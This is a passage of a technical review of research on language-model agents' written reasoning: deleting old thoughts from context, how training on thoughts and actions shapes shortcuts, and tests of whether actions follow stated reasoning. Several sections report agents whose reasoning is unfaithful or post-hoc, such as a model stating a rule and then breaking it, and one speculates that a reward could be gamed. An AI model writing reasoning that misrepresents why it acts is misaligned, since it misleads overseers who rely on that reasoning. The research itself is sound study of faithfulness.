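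Deleting every old thought raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718, and selective deletion raised it to 0.738. Nearly all the improvement came from security and web tasks.

The last row makes these gains harder to interpret. Deleting a random 5% of tokens leaves almost all of the old reasoning in place, yet it produced more than half the gain of deleting all of it. It also cut the total input by 54%, far more than the missing text could account for, so those runs must have been much shorter. Small changes to the history may lead this agent to better trajectories, or the unmodified agent may have had an unlucky set of runs, which would make every alternative look better. Repeating the baseline several times would help distinguish these explanations.

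Wang and colleagues also tried selective deletion on the full set of 260 tasks, where the average reward rose only from 0.699 to 0.718. It rose by 22.9 points on security tasks but fell by 6.4 on code, 4.2 on office and 2.2 on web tasks. Without the security tasks, the average fell from about 0.765 to 0.721. The 19.5-point gain on web tasks in the smaller set therefore seems to be a chance result of which 20 tasks it contained.

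The security result is harder to dismiss. With selective deletion, the agent did better on 39 of the 60 security tasks and worse on 12, so the difference doesn't come from just a few unusual tasks. A fault that affected the whole baseline run could still explain it. If there was no such fault, something about old thoughts hurt this agent's security work in particular.

### Facts that exist only in a thought

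Whether an agent can afford to lose a thought depends on what remains without it. Let w be the old thought and z everything else in the context. Deleting w is harmless if

p(a | z, w) = p(a | z)

for every action a the agent might take. That holds for "I have the paper" in the household run, but a conclusion the agent reached by comparing six web pages may exist nowhere else.

Wang and colleagues tested this by restarting an office task from the same intermediate point with different histories. The agent scored 0.872 on a set of rules for the finished work, whether it kept all its old thoughts or only the latest one. Deleting only the latest thought lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of them lowered it to 0.675. The size of the loss is uncertain, because in another set of runs from partway through an office task, the agent scored 0.815 with all its old thoughts deleted. It also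 wrote about four times as much new reasoning in those runs.

The latest thought may have been enough because agents tend to repeat themselves. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) notes that reasoning models restate parts of their plan as they work through later actions. Deleting the original plan then removes little information, because copies of it remain later in the trajectory.

In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk. Clearing its thoughts left the score unchanged at 0.759, although the agent wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning. The researchers also hid an error message that the agent had already seen. In all nine runs, the agent ran another command and got the same error again. When the message was visible, it went straight to editing the file in all nine. This test removed an observation rather than a thought, but it shows that an agent can recover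 a missing fact from the environment by taking an extra step.

The same pattern appeared in ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues examined 265 points where the agent was about to lose some reasoning. The agent later re-derived something, replanned or reasoned further 67.3% of the time when a plan or conclusion existed only in its thoughts, compared with 36.2% when the information was also in a file or tool output. Comparing points within the same task reduced the difference to about 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 37.

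This helps to explain why the mathematics agent in *DeepTool* needed its old thoughts. A Python program might return only "42", while the thought records which case the program was checking and what the answer would rule out. A coding agent's files hold much more of its progress. Ishmam and Marino's web agents had the least record of their progress outside their thoughts, because they lost their earlier pages entirely.

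### Long runs and old mistakes

Deleting old thoughts can matter more in longer tasks. Suppose the deletion has at most a 1% chance of changing the agent's action at any one step. Wang and colleagues show that the chance of the run changing is then at most 1 − 0.99ᴷ over K steps. That limit is about 5% for 5 steps and 39% for 50. A test of single actions could therefore show almost no effect from a deletion that often changes the outcome of a long task.

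The calculation doesn't show whether the change helps. MiniMax reports that keeping thoughts helps most on long tasks, but removing them worked better on the long security tasks. Greater task length seems to make the choice of policy matter more without determining which policy is better.

Old thoughts can also preserve mistakes. If an agent wrongly decides early that a bug is in the login page, that thought stays in its context and may affect the next twenty steps. Yao and colleagues edited one such false sentence out of an ALFWorld run. Similar mistakes could explain why deleting thoughts helped with security tasks, where an agent may have to abandon several wrong ideas before it finds the right one, but Wang and colleagues didn't check the deleted thoughts for errors. They could test this by deleting only the thoughts that later observations contradict, and comparing the result with deleting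 the same amount of correct reasoning.

Qwen3.8-Flash scored lower in three of the four settings when its old reasoning stayed in context. Repetition seems a less likely cause, at least in conversation, because the model then reused fewer phrases from earlier turns.

### The history the model learned from

A model may also do badly after a deletion because the resulting context looks unfamiliar. Let x be the task and let h, a and o be thoughts, actions and observations, numbered by step. Training on a complete trajectory teaches the model to predict step 3 from

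x, h₁, a₁, o₁, h₂, a₂, o₂

If the program deletes old thoughts at run time, the model has to act from

x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂

The second context contains less information, and it also shows an agent that apparently acts without thinking. The model may continue that pattern. In a different prompt format from the one described earlier, *Computation, Not Memory* found that deleting old thoughts to remove memory also removed most of the computation, because two models almost stopped writing new thoughts. Between 82% and 87% of their turns contained fewer than 20 characters of reasoning, compared with 13% to 16% when the old thoughts remained.

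This could explain some of the benefit of keeping thoughts in the MiniMax and *DeepTool* experiments, since both models trained on histories that included earlier thoughts. If He and colleagues used the same weights for both conditions, the condition without old thoughts was at a disadvantage whether or not the model needed the information in them.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the results. DeepSeek V4 Flash normally retains its earlier reasoning when it calls tools, so deletion should have hurt it too. With deletion, it did slightly worse on three of the four kinds of task in the full benchmark but much better on security. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), which tests Qwen3 models of several sizes, attributes the difference to the model. Training history could contribute to that difference, but models also differ in many other ways.

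An experiment could separate the effect of lost information from that of an unfamiliar format by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same trajectories, one with older thoughts kept in the history and one with them removed. Each copy would then run with and without its older thoughts. If only familiarity matters, each copy should do best with the kind of history it trained on, and the two should score about the same under those conditions. If the older thoughts hold information the agent needs, the copy that trained and ran with them should score higher than the copy that trained and ran without them.

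### Building training examples to match

Developers can avoid the mismatch without waiting for that experiment by deciding what the agent will remember in use and building the training data to match. If the agent will keep its thoughts, they can train on complete trajectories. If it will lose them, each step needs its own training example, with the older thoughts deleted from the history and the current thought kept. The loss should cover only the current thought and action. If it also covered the earlier actions, whose thoughts are now missing, the model would learn to take those actions without writing a thought first.

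Separate examples repeat a lot of text. For example, a ten-step run might have 300 tokens in each thought, 50 in each action and 650 in each observation. Ignoring the task description and the final observation, the complete trajectory has 9,350 tokens, while ten separate examples with older thoughts deleted have 35,000 in total.

Most of this repetition is avoidable. MiniMax's training system merges examples that begin with the same text into a tree and processes the shared part once. Here the trunk would contain the first nine actions and observations, and each thought would branch off with the action that followed it. The total would be 9,800 tokens, of which 450 are repeated because the nine earlier actions each appear twice, once after their thoughts and once in the history without them.

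Some agents manage their history in more complicated ways, for example by summarising it or discarding everything after a certain length. MiniMax's system can reproduce such rules during training if they are known. For other agents, it records the exact context that the model received at each call and trains on that. Recording the context is the safer default because it requires no assumptions about what the program deleted. But if the deletion rule changes, the recorded contexts will no longer match what the model receives, and the developers would have to collect new runs or rebuild the old ones.

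## What training on thoughts improves

Deleting thoughts from a trained agent shows how much it depends on them, but not how training changed that dependence. Training on thoughts and actions may improve an agent by making it better at reasoning its way to an action. It may also make the agent better at choosing actions directly from the task and the history, in which case writing a thought helps no more than before. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these effects by testing agents with and without thoughts throughout training.

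They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in three environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. For supervised fine-tuning, they used successful trajectories from GPT-5.4, with prompts that ask for reasoning before each action, so this part is distillation. In the reinforcement learning runs, the models learned from their own thoughts and actions.

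### Two actions from every checkpoint

At each checkpoint, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the action the model chose after its usual reasoning with the action it chose when they made it skip reasoning by starting its response with the action tag. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the model's context contained the task, recent observations and actions, and the available commands, but none of its earlier thoughts, so the comparison there tests the effect of computation at the current step rather than memory of earlier thoughts.

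As training went on, reasoned and direct actions both matched GPT-5.4's choices more often on held-out steps from its trajectories, and they improved at about the same pace. They also agreed with each other more often. Reasoned actions did better than direct ones when the agents carried out whole tasks they had not trained on, but the gap stayed about the same from checkpoint to checkpoint.

One unrelated mistake can decide whether a long run succeeds, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge which of the two actions was better in the same situation. Its preference for reasoned actions was also stable across checkpoints. People manually checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 93.

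After training, the models still benefited from writing thoughts, but not noticeably more than before. They could use much of what they had learned without writing any thoughts.

### Swapping in a thought from another situation

A second experiment tested what happens when the thought conflicts with the rest of the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues took a thought from a different situation, where it had led to a different action, inserted it as if the model had just written it, and made the model act immediately. In the household example, an agent holding a sheet of paper might be given the thought that it should open the fridge to cool a tomato.

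Later checkpoints more often ignored the inserted thought and kept the action they would have chosen directly. The trend appeared in all three environments, in a Llama model as well as Qwen3, and under reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that training ties the action more closely to the prompt (everything in the context before the thought).

### Attention, gradients and long prompts

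Their explanation starts from the length of an agent's prompt, which usually far exceeds the length of its thought. When a language model predicts an action token, its attention layers combine information from all the earlier tokens and give each one a weight. Let αᵢ be the weight on token i, vᵢ the vector that the token contributes, L the loss on the action token, and δ the gradient of L with respect to the combined vector. Then

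∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ δ

A token with twice the attention weight receives twice the training signal along this route. Nearly 80% of the attention during action prediction fell on the prompt. The researchers also measured the gradient of the action loss at every token directly, and the prompt's share was about 73% in ALFWorld, 77% to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83% to 85% in BFCL. They argue that if the prompt already predicts the right action, training will mostly strengthen the direct route from prompt to action.

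This makes a shortcut plausible, but the attention totals largely reflect the lengths of the prompt and the thought. If the prompt has 90% of the tokens and gets 80% of the attention, and the thought accounts for the rest, each thought token gets on average 2.25 times as much attention as each prompt token. Liu, Wang and colleagues reply that more than half of the most heavily attended tokens are also in the prompt, but a random sample of tokens would give the same result if the prompt makes up most of the text. A single token in the thought, such as the number in "desk 1", can also determine the action while receiving very little of the total attention.

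Tasks with short prompts provide a better test. On the question sets MATH, MedQA (medicine) and GPQA (science), agreement between direct and reasoned answers did not rise over training. This fits the explanation, but the tasks differ in more than length, since a household observation often makes the next action obvious and a mathematics problem rarely contains its own answer. Adding a long, irrelevant history to the mathematics problems would show whether length alone produces the effect.

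### Removing the action loss from some examples

If the action loss creates a shortcut, training on fewer actions should weaken it. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the action loss from a random 30% of the training examples but kept the thought loss. They also kept the loss on the tag that opens an action, so the models still learned when to stop thinking and act. GUI-Libra instead gives action tokens extra weight.

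The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B after supervised fine-tuning and after some alternatives to it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one response to another, and here the rejected response came from a different prompt chosen at random. FRODO, an earlier method for making models rely on their reasoning, also uses DPO.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
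|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning with fewer action losses | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO with fewer action losses | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The change raised the score on ALFWorld from 0.55 to 0.63 but helped much less on ScienceWorld, where both DPO and FRODO did better. Combining the change with DPO gave the best result in every environment.

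Under reinforcement learning, scores improved most on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, the researchers left two types of task out of training: cooling an object before putting it away, and placing two objects. Each cell shows the score with ordinary training, followed by the score with fewer action losses.

| Model and tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, familiar | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
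| Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.63 → 0.69 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons and were unchanged in the other. Most of the gains were small, but Liu, Wang and colleagues averaged three runs per setting.

It is less clear why the method works. The gap between reasoned and direct actions grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and changed inconsistently in BFCL. Later checkpoints also no longer became more resistant to swapped thoughts. Both results fit the shortcut explanation. But the amount of action loss removed hardly mattered in ALFWorld, where removing it from 10% of the examples gave 0.61 and removing it from 70% gave 0.60. If the action loss on each example strengthened the shortcut, removing it from seven times as many examples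 would probably have made more difference.

The models may have overfitted less to GPT-5.4's actions. A useful control would leave out 30% of the examples entirely. If that worked as well, the benefit would have little to do with the balance between thoughts and actions.

### Other explanations for a flat gap

Starting a response with the action tag gives the model an input that was rare or absent in training, and such format changes can greatly reduce performance. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on expert actions without thoughts, then forced it to reason at length before acting. Its success rate fell from 80.5% to 25.8% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to zero on WebShop.

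Liu, Wang and colleagues forced the opposite change, from thinking to acting directly, which may well do less harm. Still, the gap they measured is the sum of the benefit of the thought and the penalty for an unfamiliar format. A flat gap would mean that the benefit was shrinking if the penalty grew as the habit of thinking became stronger, or that the benefit was growing if the penalty fell as the models got used to the tag.

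The gap between success rates with and without thoughts can also stay the same in percentage points while the usefulness of thoughts changes. Suppose an early checkpoint succeeds on 40% of tasks directly and 50% with thoughts, and a later one on 80% and 90%. The gap is ten points both times, but thoughts prevent a sixth of the early checkpoint's failures and half of the later one's, so thinking has become more effective on the tasks that remain difficult.

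The swapped-thought results may also reflect agents correctly ignoring irrelevant thoughts. An agent looking for a lamp should ignore a thought about cooling a tomato, and a better agent should do so more reliably. Following the inserted thought may even require a command that isn't available in the current room. The researchers also cut the inserted thoughts off at various points, and those cut off early may not specify an action.

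Thoughts that fit the situation have much more influence. *Computation, Not Memory* describes pairs of histories from a file-management task that differ only in whether one log file is locked. The agent must move unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. With the same substitution, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs.

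*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a small grid. The researchers combined 396 prompts with the beginnings of thoughts from other positions on the same grid. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had followed the transplanted thought, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the prompt.

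Neither experiment involved fine-tuning a model on agent trajectories, so the results don't contradict a trend that develops during such training. They do show that the choice of inserted thought matters a great deal. Running the file-management test on a series of checkpoints would be a fairer way to find out whether training makes agents ignore their reasoning.

Okcu and colleagues also found that a model's confidence affects how easily text can change its choice. They added a sentence endorsing the model's second-choice move to its reasoning. The sentence always changed the model's choice when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Training tends to make a model more confident in its actions, so swapping thoughts could have less effect on later checkpoints for that reason alone.

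### Learning the commands

Some of the parallel improvement may come from learning what an environment's commands look like, which would help with or without a thought. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by renaming commands without changing the tasks or what each command does. The agents could read a description of every renamed command.

Before training on trajectories, Qwen3-8B scored 46% on ALFWorld with the original names and 47% and 52% with two sets of new names. Training raised the first score to 51% but lowered the other two to 36.5% and 37.5%. Trained agents kept writing "go to" when the command had become "navigate to", even after repeated error messages.

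Gu and colleagues didn't compare training with and without thoughts, so these failures can't be attributed to thoughts. Their results show that an agent may act better on a benchmark partly because it is familiar with the benchmark's wording. The problem didn't always get worse with training. On database tasks, scores with new names fell early and later recovered.

### From GPT-5.4's trajectories to the model's own

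The supervised results could depend on having GPT-5.4 as a teacher. Its actions may be better than any the student could have found by reasoning, so the student can improve its direct actions by copying them. A model that trains only on its own successful runs has no such source of better actions.

The reinforcement learning runs are closer to self-training. In these runs too, direct and reasoned actions agreed more often as training went on, and swapped thoughts had less effect on later checkpoints. Both trends can therefore occur without a teacher's text. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on its own filtered trajectories, the method used in STaR, so whether the trends would also appear with that method is still a guess.

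If an agent reasons its way to the right actions and then trains on those runs, it may learn to take the same actions without writing out thoughts first. Its direct actions would then probably improve and agree more with its reasoned ones, because its earlier thoughts had found the right actions for it to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that models can absorb written steps in this way for one simple problem, finding the parity of a set of bits, if training removes the steps gradually.

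A flat gap is also compatible with the 7.9-point loss that Lù and Reddy found when they deleted thoughts from the training data, because they compared two students with different training, while Liu, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of running the same model. In the two-by-two design, a flat gap means that S₁₁ − S₁₀ stays constant over training. The benefit of training on thoughts for an agent that doesn't write them, S₁₀ − S₀₀, could still be any size.

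### Robots that learn from thoughts without writing them

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale et al., 2025) measured that benefit in models that control a robot arm from camera images. The thoughts they trained on listed a plan, the current subtask, the positions of objects and the gripper, and the next movement. Other models wrote most of this text after the demonstrations were complete, and in simulation the object positions came from the simulator. These post-hoc thoughts contained information that the actions alone didn't provide.

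One version of the model trained on examples with thoughts before actions, but some examples left out the thoughts so that it also practiced acting directly. Another first learned to write thoughts, then trained on actions alone. The table gives success rates in percent on simulated tasks and on a real robot.

| Training | At run time | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Acts directly | 67.4 | 50.5 |
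| Thoughts missing from some examples | Acts directly | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Thoughts first, then actions | Acts directly | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Thoughts in every example | Writes thoughts | 76.6 | 77.5 |

In simulation, training on thoughts added 9 points even though the model never wrote any at run time, and writing them added almost nothing more. On the real robot, the better of the two direct versions gained about 19 of the 27 points, and writing thoughts added the other 8. The standard errors for the real robot are between 4 and 5 points, so the split between 19 and 8 is approximate.

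Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the model to memorise the reasoning. The real tasks included unfamiliar objects, where a written object position could guide the gripper. The direct versions, which leave thoughts out at run time, do have the advantage of choosing actions about three times as fast.

In further simulation variants, the model scored 70.3% when thoughts appeared in the context but not in the loss. Including them in the loss raised the score to 76.4%, so learning to predict the thoughts seems to account for much of the gain. Replacing the thoughts with meaningless tokens lowered the score to about 64%, below training on actions alone, so extra computation by itself did not help this model.

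### Rationales placed after the answer

A simpler way to stop a model from using its reasoning is to put the reasoning last. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, did this for multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B saw each correct answer and wrote a rationale for it. Three smaller models then learned to write the answer first and the rationale afterwards. With the same symbols as before, and a for the answer, the loss is

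−log p(a | c) − log p(h | c, a)

When a model writes its rationale after the answer, the answer doesn't depend on the rationale, so any benefit must come from changes to the model's weights. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained without rationales, 67.2% with rationales before the answer and 70.9% with rationales after it. Putting rationales last was better for all three models on all three sets of questions.

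Rationales placed after the answer didn't have to make sense. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words in each rationale, GPT-2 still scored 69.6% with this order, but only 34.6% when the shuffled rationales came before the answer. A few important words worked as well as the full text, so the models may have learned mainly which ideas connect a question to its answer.

This helps explain why WebClipper's incoherent thoughts did so much harm. They came before the action, so the agent had to write similar thoughts and then act on them. But the finding may not apply to agents in general, because it comes from small models answering single commonsense questions, where an association between words is often enough to get the answer. An agent that has to compare six web pages needs to make the comparison before it acts.

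### Reflecting on actions the agent might have taken

In the robot and multiple-choice experiments, other models wrote the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had each agent write its own, but let it see what different actions led to. Their self-reflection method works as follows:

1. At each step of an expert demonstration, sample a few alternative actions from the model.
2. Carry out the expert's action and the alternatives, and record what the environment returns.
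3. Show the model these results and ask it to explain why the expert's action is better.
4. Train the model to write the explanation and then take the expert's action, and mix these examples with the original demonstrations.

The model writes the explanations itself, but only after it knows both the action and its result. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on STaR-style rationales, which it wrote for the expert's actions without seeing any results. In world modelling, a further method that used no explanations, the model first learned to predict each action's result and then trained on the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

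| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| STaR-style rationales | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |
| World modelling | 58.6 | 85.9 |

The same model wrote both the harmful rationales and the helpful reflections. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to invented facts. This seems reasonable, because a model that must justify an action without seeing its consequences has to guess what they are. Training an agent on self-generated thoughts can therefore make it considerably worse than training it without thoughts.

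World modelling did as well as self-reflection on these two benchmarks, so most of the gain there may come from learning what actions do. The explanations seem to have helped on travel planning, which involves many constraints. Self-reflection beat world modelling there by 4 to 10 points for all three models tested.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, argue that training on written reflections is still imitation, because the model learns to reproduce a reflection and may not learn to judge actions for itself. In their method, the model sees an expert's action and one of its own alternatives in random order, writes its own thoughts about them, and then picks one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for picking the expert's action. The model then trains on the expert's actions in the ordinary way.

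The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B. The ScienceWorld figures are the percentage of single steps on which the model chose the expert's action, and the others are success rates.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 85.7 | 82.8 | 28.0 | 42.8 |
| Self-reflection | 87.9 | 85.8 | 31.0 | 45.6 |
| Critical training, then expert actions | 91.4 | 87.3 | 31.6 | 48.7 |

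Critical training did at least as well in every comparison, but its leads were mostly small. The ALFWorld differences were five tasks out of 140 and two out of 134. With Qwen3-4B, the two methods tied on familiar tasks, and critical training won by four tasks on unfamiliar ones. The ScienceWorld difference was measured over 10,000 steps and is unlikely to be chance, but choosing the expert's next action doesn't show that a model can complete an experiment. Critical training also adds a stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of producing a reflection rather than imitating one.

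Written thoughts also seem to protect the model's general reasoning from the damage done by training on actions alone. After training on ALFWorld actions without thoughts, Qwen3-8B's score on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 51.5% to 44.6%. The score was 51.9% after training with self-reflection and 53.4% after critical training alone.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also write that their reward forces the model to find reasoning that "causally leads to correct action selection". But the reward depends on the choice, so it has the same weakness as an outcome filter, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. The model could also learn to pick the action it would be less likely to take, since the incorrect candidate always came from an earlier version of itself.

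## Tests of whether actions follow from the stated reasoning

An agent's action can diverge from its stated reasoning at three points within a step. Suppose an agent in the household task has the paper and needs a lamp. It writes that lamps are usually on desks, says it will go to desk 1, and issues that command.

| Link | Example of a break |
|---|---|
| Cause to reasoning | The model picks desk 1 because that command comes first in the list, but writes about lamps. |
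| Reasoning to decision | The model writes that lamps are usually on desks, then announces that it will go to the shelf. |
| Decision to action | The model announces desk 1, then issues the command for shelf 1. |

Checking whether the command matches the announced decision is easy, but a match is weak evidence of why the agent acted. If an agent always picked the first command in the list and then wrote a justification for it, its decisions and actions would always match. Its reasoning might also look sound, because there are often some good reasons to choose the first command. The reasoning would still be unfaithful, because the order of the list determined the action.

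Some researchers use "faithful" for a different property. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a reasoning step unfaithful if the information available to the agent doesn't support it well enough. The sentence about lamps could pass their test even if it had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

### Stated decisions in a poker game

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. They followed prompts and had no training on trajectories from the game. On each turn they could fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. Some prompts asked for reasoning, then a labelled line naming the decision, then the action in a format the game program could read.

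Wang used two programs to find the stated decision. One read the labelled line, and the other searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The table shows how often the decision each program found differed from the action.

| Model | Free text | Labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

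The free-text search often picked the wrong phrase, because a player weighing its options mentions several actions. It also found a decision in only 51% of Haiku's responses. Judging by the confidence intervals, Haiku's two rates come from about 200 and about 1,900 decisions, so different prompts may explain part of the difference between them. Gemini's two rates differ almost as much, but both are consistent with a single set of about 440 responses.

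The models therefore nearly always took the action stated in the labelled line. This helps anyone who wants to predict an action just before it happens. But the line comes right before the action, so a model can match it by repeating one word.

### A rule that the model states and then breaks

To test the link from reasoning to decision, Wang had Haiku write down the numbers and the rule behind each choice. Equity is a player's estimated chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. The prompt supplied this rule:

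- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku wrote that its equity was 0.42 and its pot odds were 0.167. A player who must pay 10 chips to stay in for a pot of 50, for example, has pot odds of 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku's equity was almost twice that, so it should have raised under the rule. Haiku restated the rule correctly but decided to call, writing that the hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents.

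Calling was reasonable because, with the chip counts above and ignoring later bets, it gains 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average compared with folding. Pot odds can't show whether raising would gain more, so Haiku's comment may even be better poker than the rule. The decision contradicts the rule and fits the comment, but the comment comes after the decision in the log. Haiku may have been reporting something that influenced the choice, or justifying a decision it had already written.

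Haiku completed the labelled lines in 1,928 decisions. In 731 of them, its decision differed from the one the rule gives when a simulation calculates the equity. Wang could classify 653 of these errors:

- In 37.8%, Haiku's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, Haiku misapplied the rule to reasonable numbers, as in the hand above.
- The other 28.8% were close to a threshold.

All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious. If Haiku were simply bad at comparing numbers, it would have made mistakes in both directions, so something else was making it avoid raising. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule, and misapplications made up 8.4% of its classified errors.

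This check requires only that the model stated the rule, whether or not the rule is good. This limits where researchers can use it, because most agents' thoughts, such as "the lamp is probably on a desk", are too vague to contradict a decision so clearly.

### Knowing what to do and doing something else

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap between stated reasoning and actions. The agents played a bandit game, in which each of several buttons gives a random reward with an unknown average. An agent has 50 presses and must balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one found so far.

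A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It gives each button a value, which in a common version is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent knows little about. An untried button has an infinite value, so it always comes next.

One example prompt has five buttons. Green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5. UCB chooses yellow, which nobody has pressed. Red has the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried, at 0.5 + √(2 ln 5) ≈ 2.29, so Schmied and colleagues would call red the greedy action.

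They prompted Gemma2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. In 87% of cases, its rationale identified the right button. Yet the results section reports that after correct rationales the model chose the greedy action 58% of the time and the right one only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

The prompt dictated the algorithm, so Gemma may never have used the calculation to choose its actions. The problem may also be narrower than a general failure to act on reasoning, because the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's performance when the experimenters had it try every button at the start. It seems to have had particular trouble pressing untried buttons.

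Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions on rationales the models had written themselves. The reward was the button's payoff, with a penalty of 5 for an invalid action. After training, both models lost less reward relative to the best button. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates. It also became less likely to copy the most frequent action in its history. When that action had few repetitions, the rate of copying fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward for untried buttons increased exploration further. When trained without written rationales, the smaller model barely reached the level it had achieved with prompted reasoning and no training.

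The abstract says that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the main text measures the gap only in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. Better exploration doesn't establish that actions now follow the rationales. A payoff reward could make the two match by changing the actions, or by changing the rationales to justify what the agent was already going to press. Repeating the UCB test on the smaller models before and after training would help distinguish these cases.

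### Phone agents that miss what they describe

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for similar gaps in agents fine-tuned to operate phones. One of them, UI-TARS, learned partly from its own runs and partly from thoughts written for human actions that were already known. Another model inferred the action each thought implied, and the researchers compared both that action and the agent's actual action with the correct one. An execution gap occurs when the thought implies the correct action but the agent does something else, and a reasoning gap occurs when the agent acts correctly but the thought implies something else.

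Execution gaps were more common in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Even the 72-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS had them in over 10% of steps on one benchmark. But many of these may be grounding errors, where the agent tries to do what it wrote but clicks in the wrong place, as when it writes "tap the 7:00 switch" and clicks just beside it.

Reasoning gaps are better evidence that an agent disregards its thoughts. They outnumbered execution gaps for UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI on the AITZ dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the agents learned during supervised fine-tuning. That explanation would fit Liu, Wang and colleagues' finding that swapping an agent's thoughts changed its actions less at later checkpoints.

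The weak point is the model that infers the action implied by the thought. It also sees the screenshot and the history, so it could find the correct action without relying on the thought. It is also one of the agents under test. Two people labelled a sample of 1,800 steps to check it, but Dong and colleagues dropped the cases where the two disagreed or couldn't decide, which were probably the hardest to interpret. Given the poker result, gaps of this size need to be measured more directly, such as with a labelled line naming the screen element before each click.

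### Cutting the reasoning short

The comparisons above don't alter the model's reasoning, so they can reveal contradictions but can't show whether the text influenced the action. Lanham and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed.

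Okcu and colleagues used fine-grained truncation on gpt-oss-20b, the prompted model in their grid game. They interrupted its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move each time. The probability of the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through.

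In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the written reasoning committed to a move. In all but one of them, the model's preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. A person reading the reasoning would therefore think the model was still deciding when its choice was already stable.

The second half may still be useful. Some of it may be checking, which could have changed the choice if it had found a mistake. The first half clearly mattered, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

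Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a flaw in simple truncation tests. Their agent, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. Cutting the agent's reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so the effect of truncation alone does not show that the decisions depend strongly on the reasoning.

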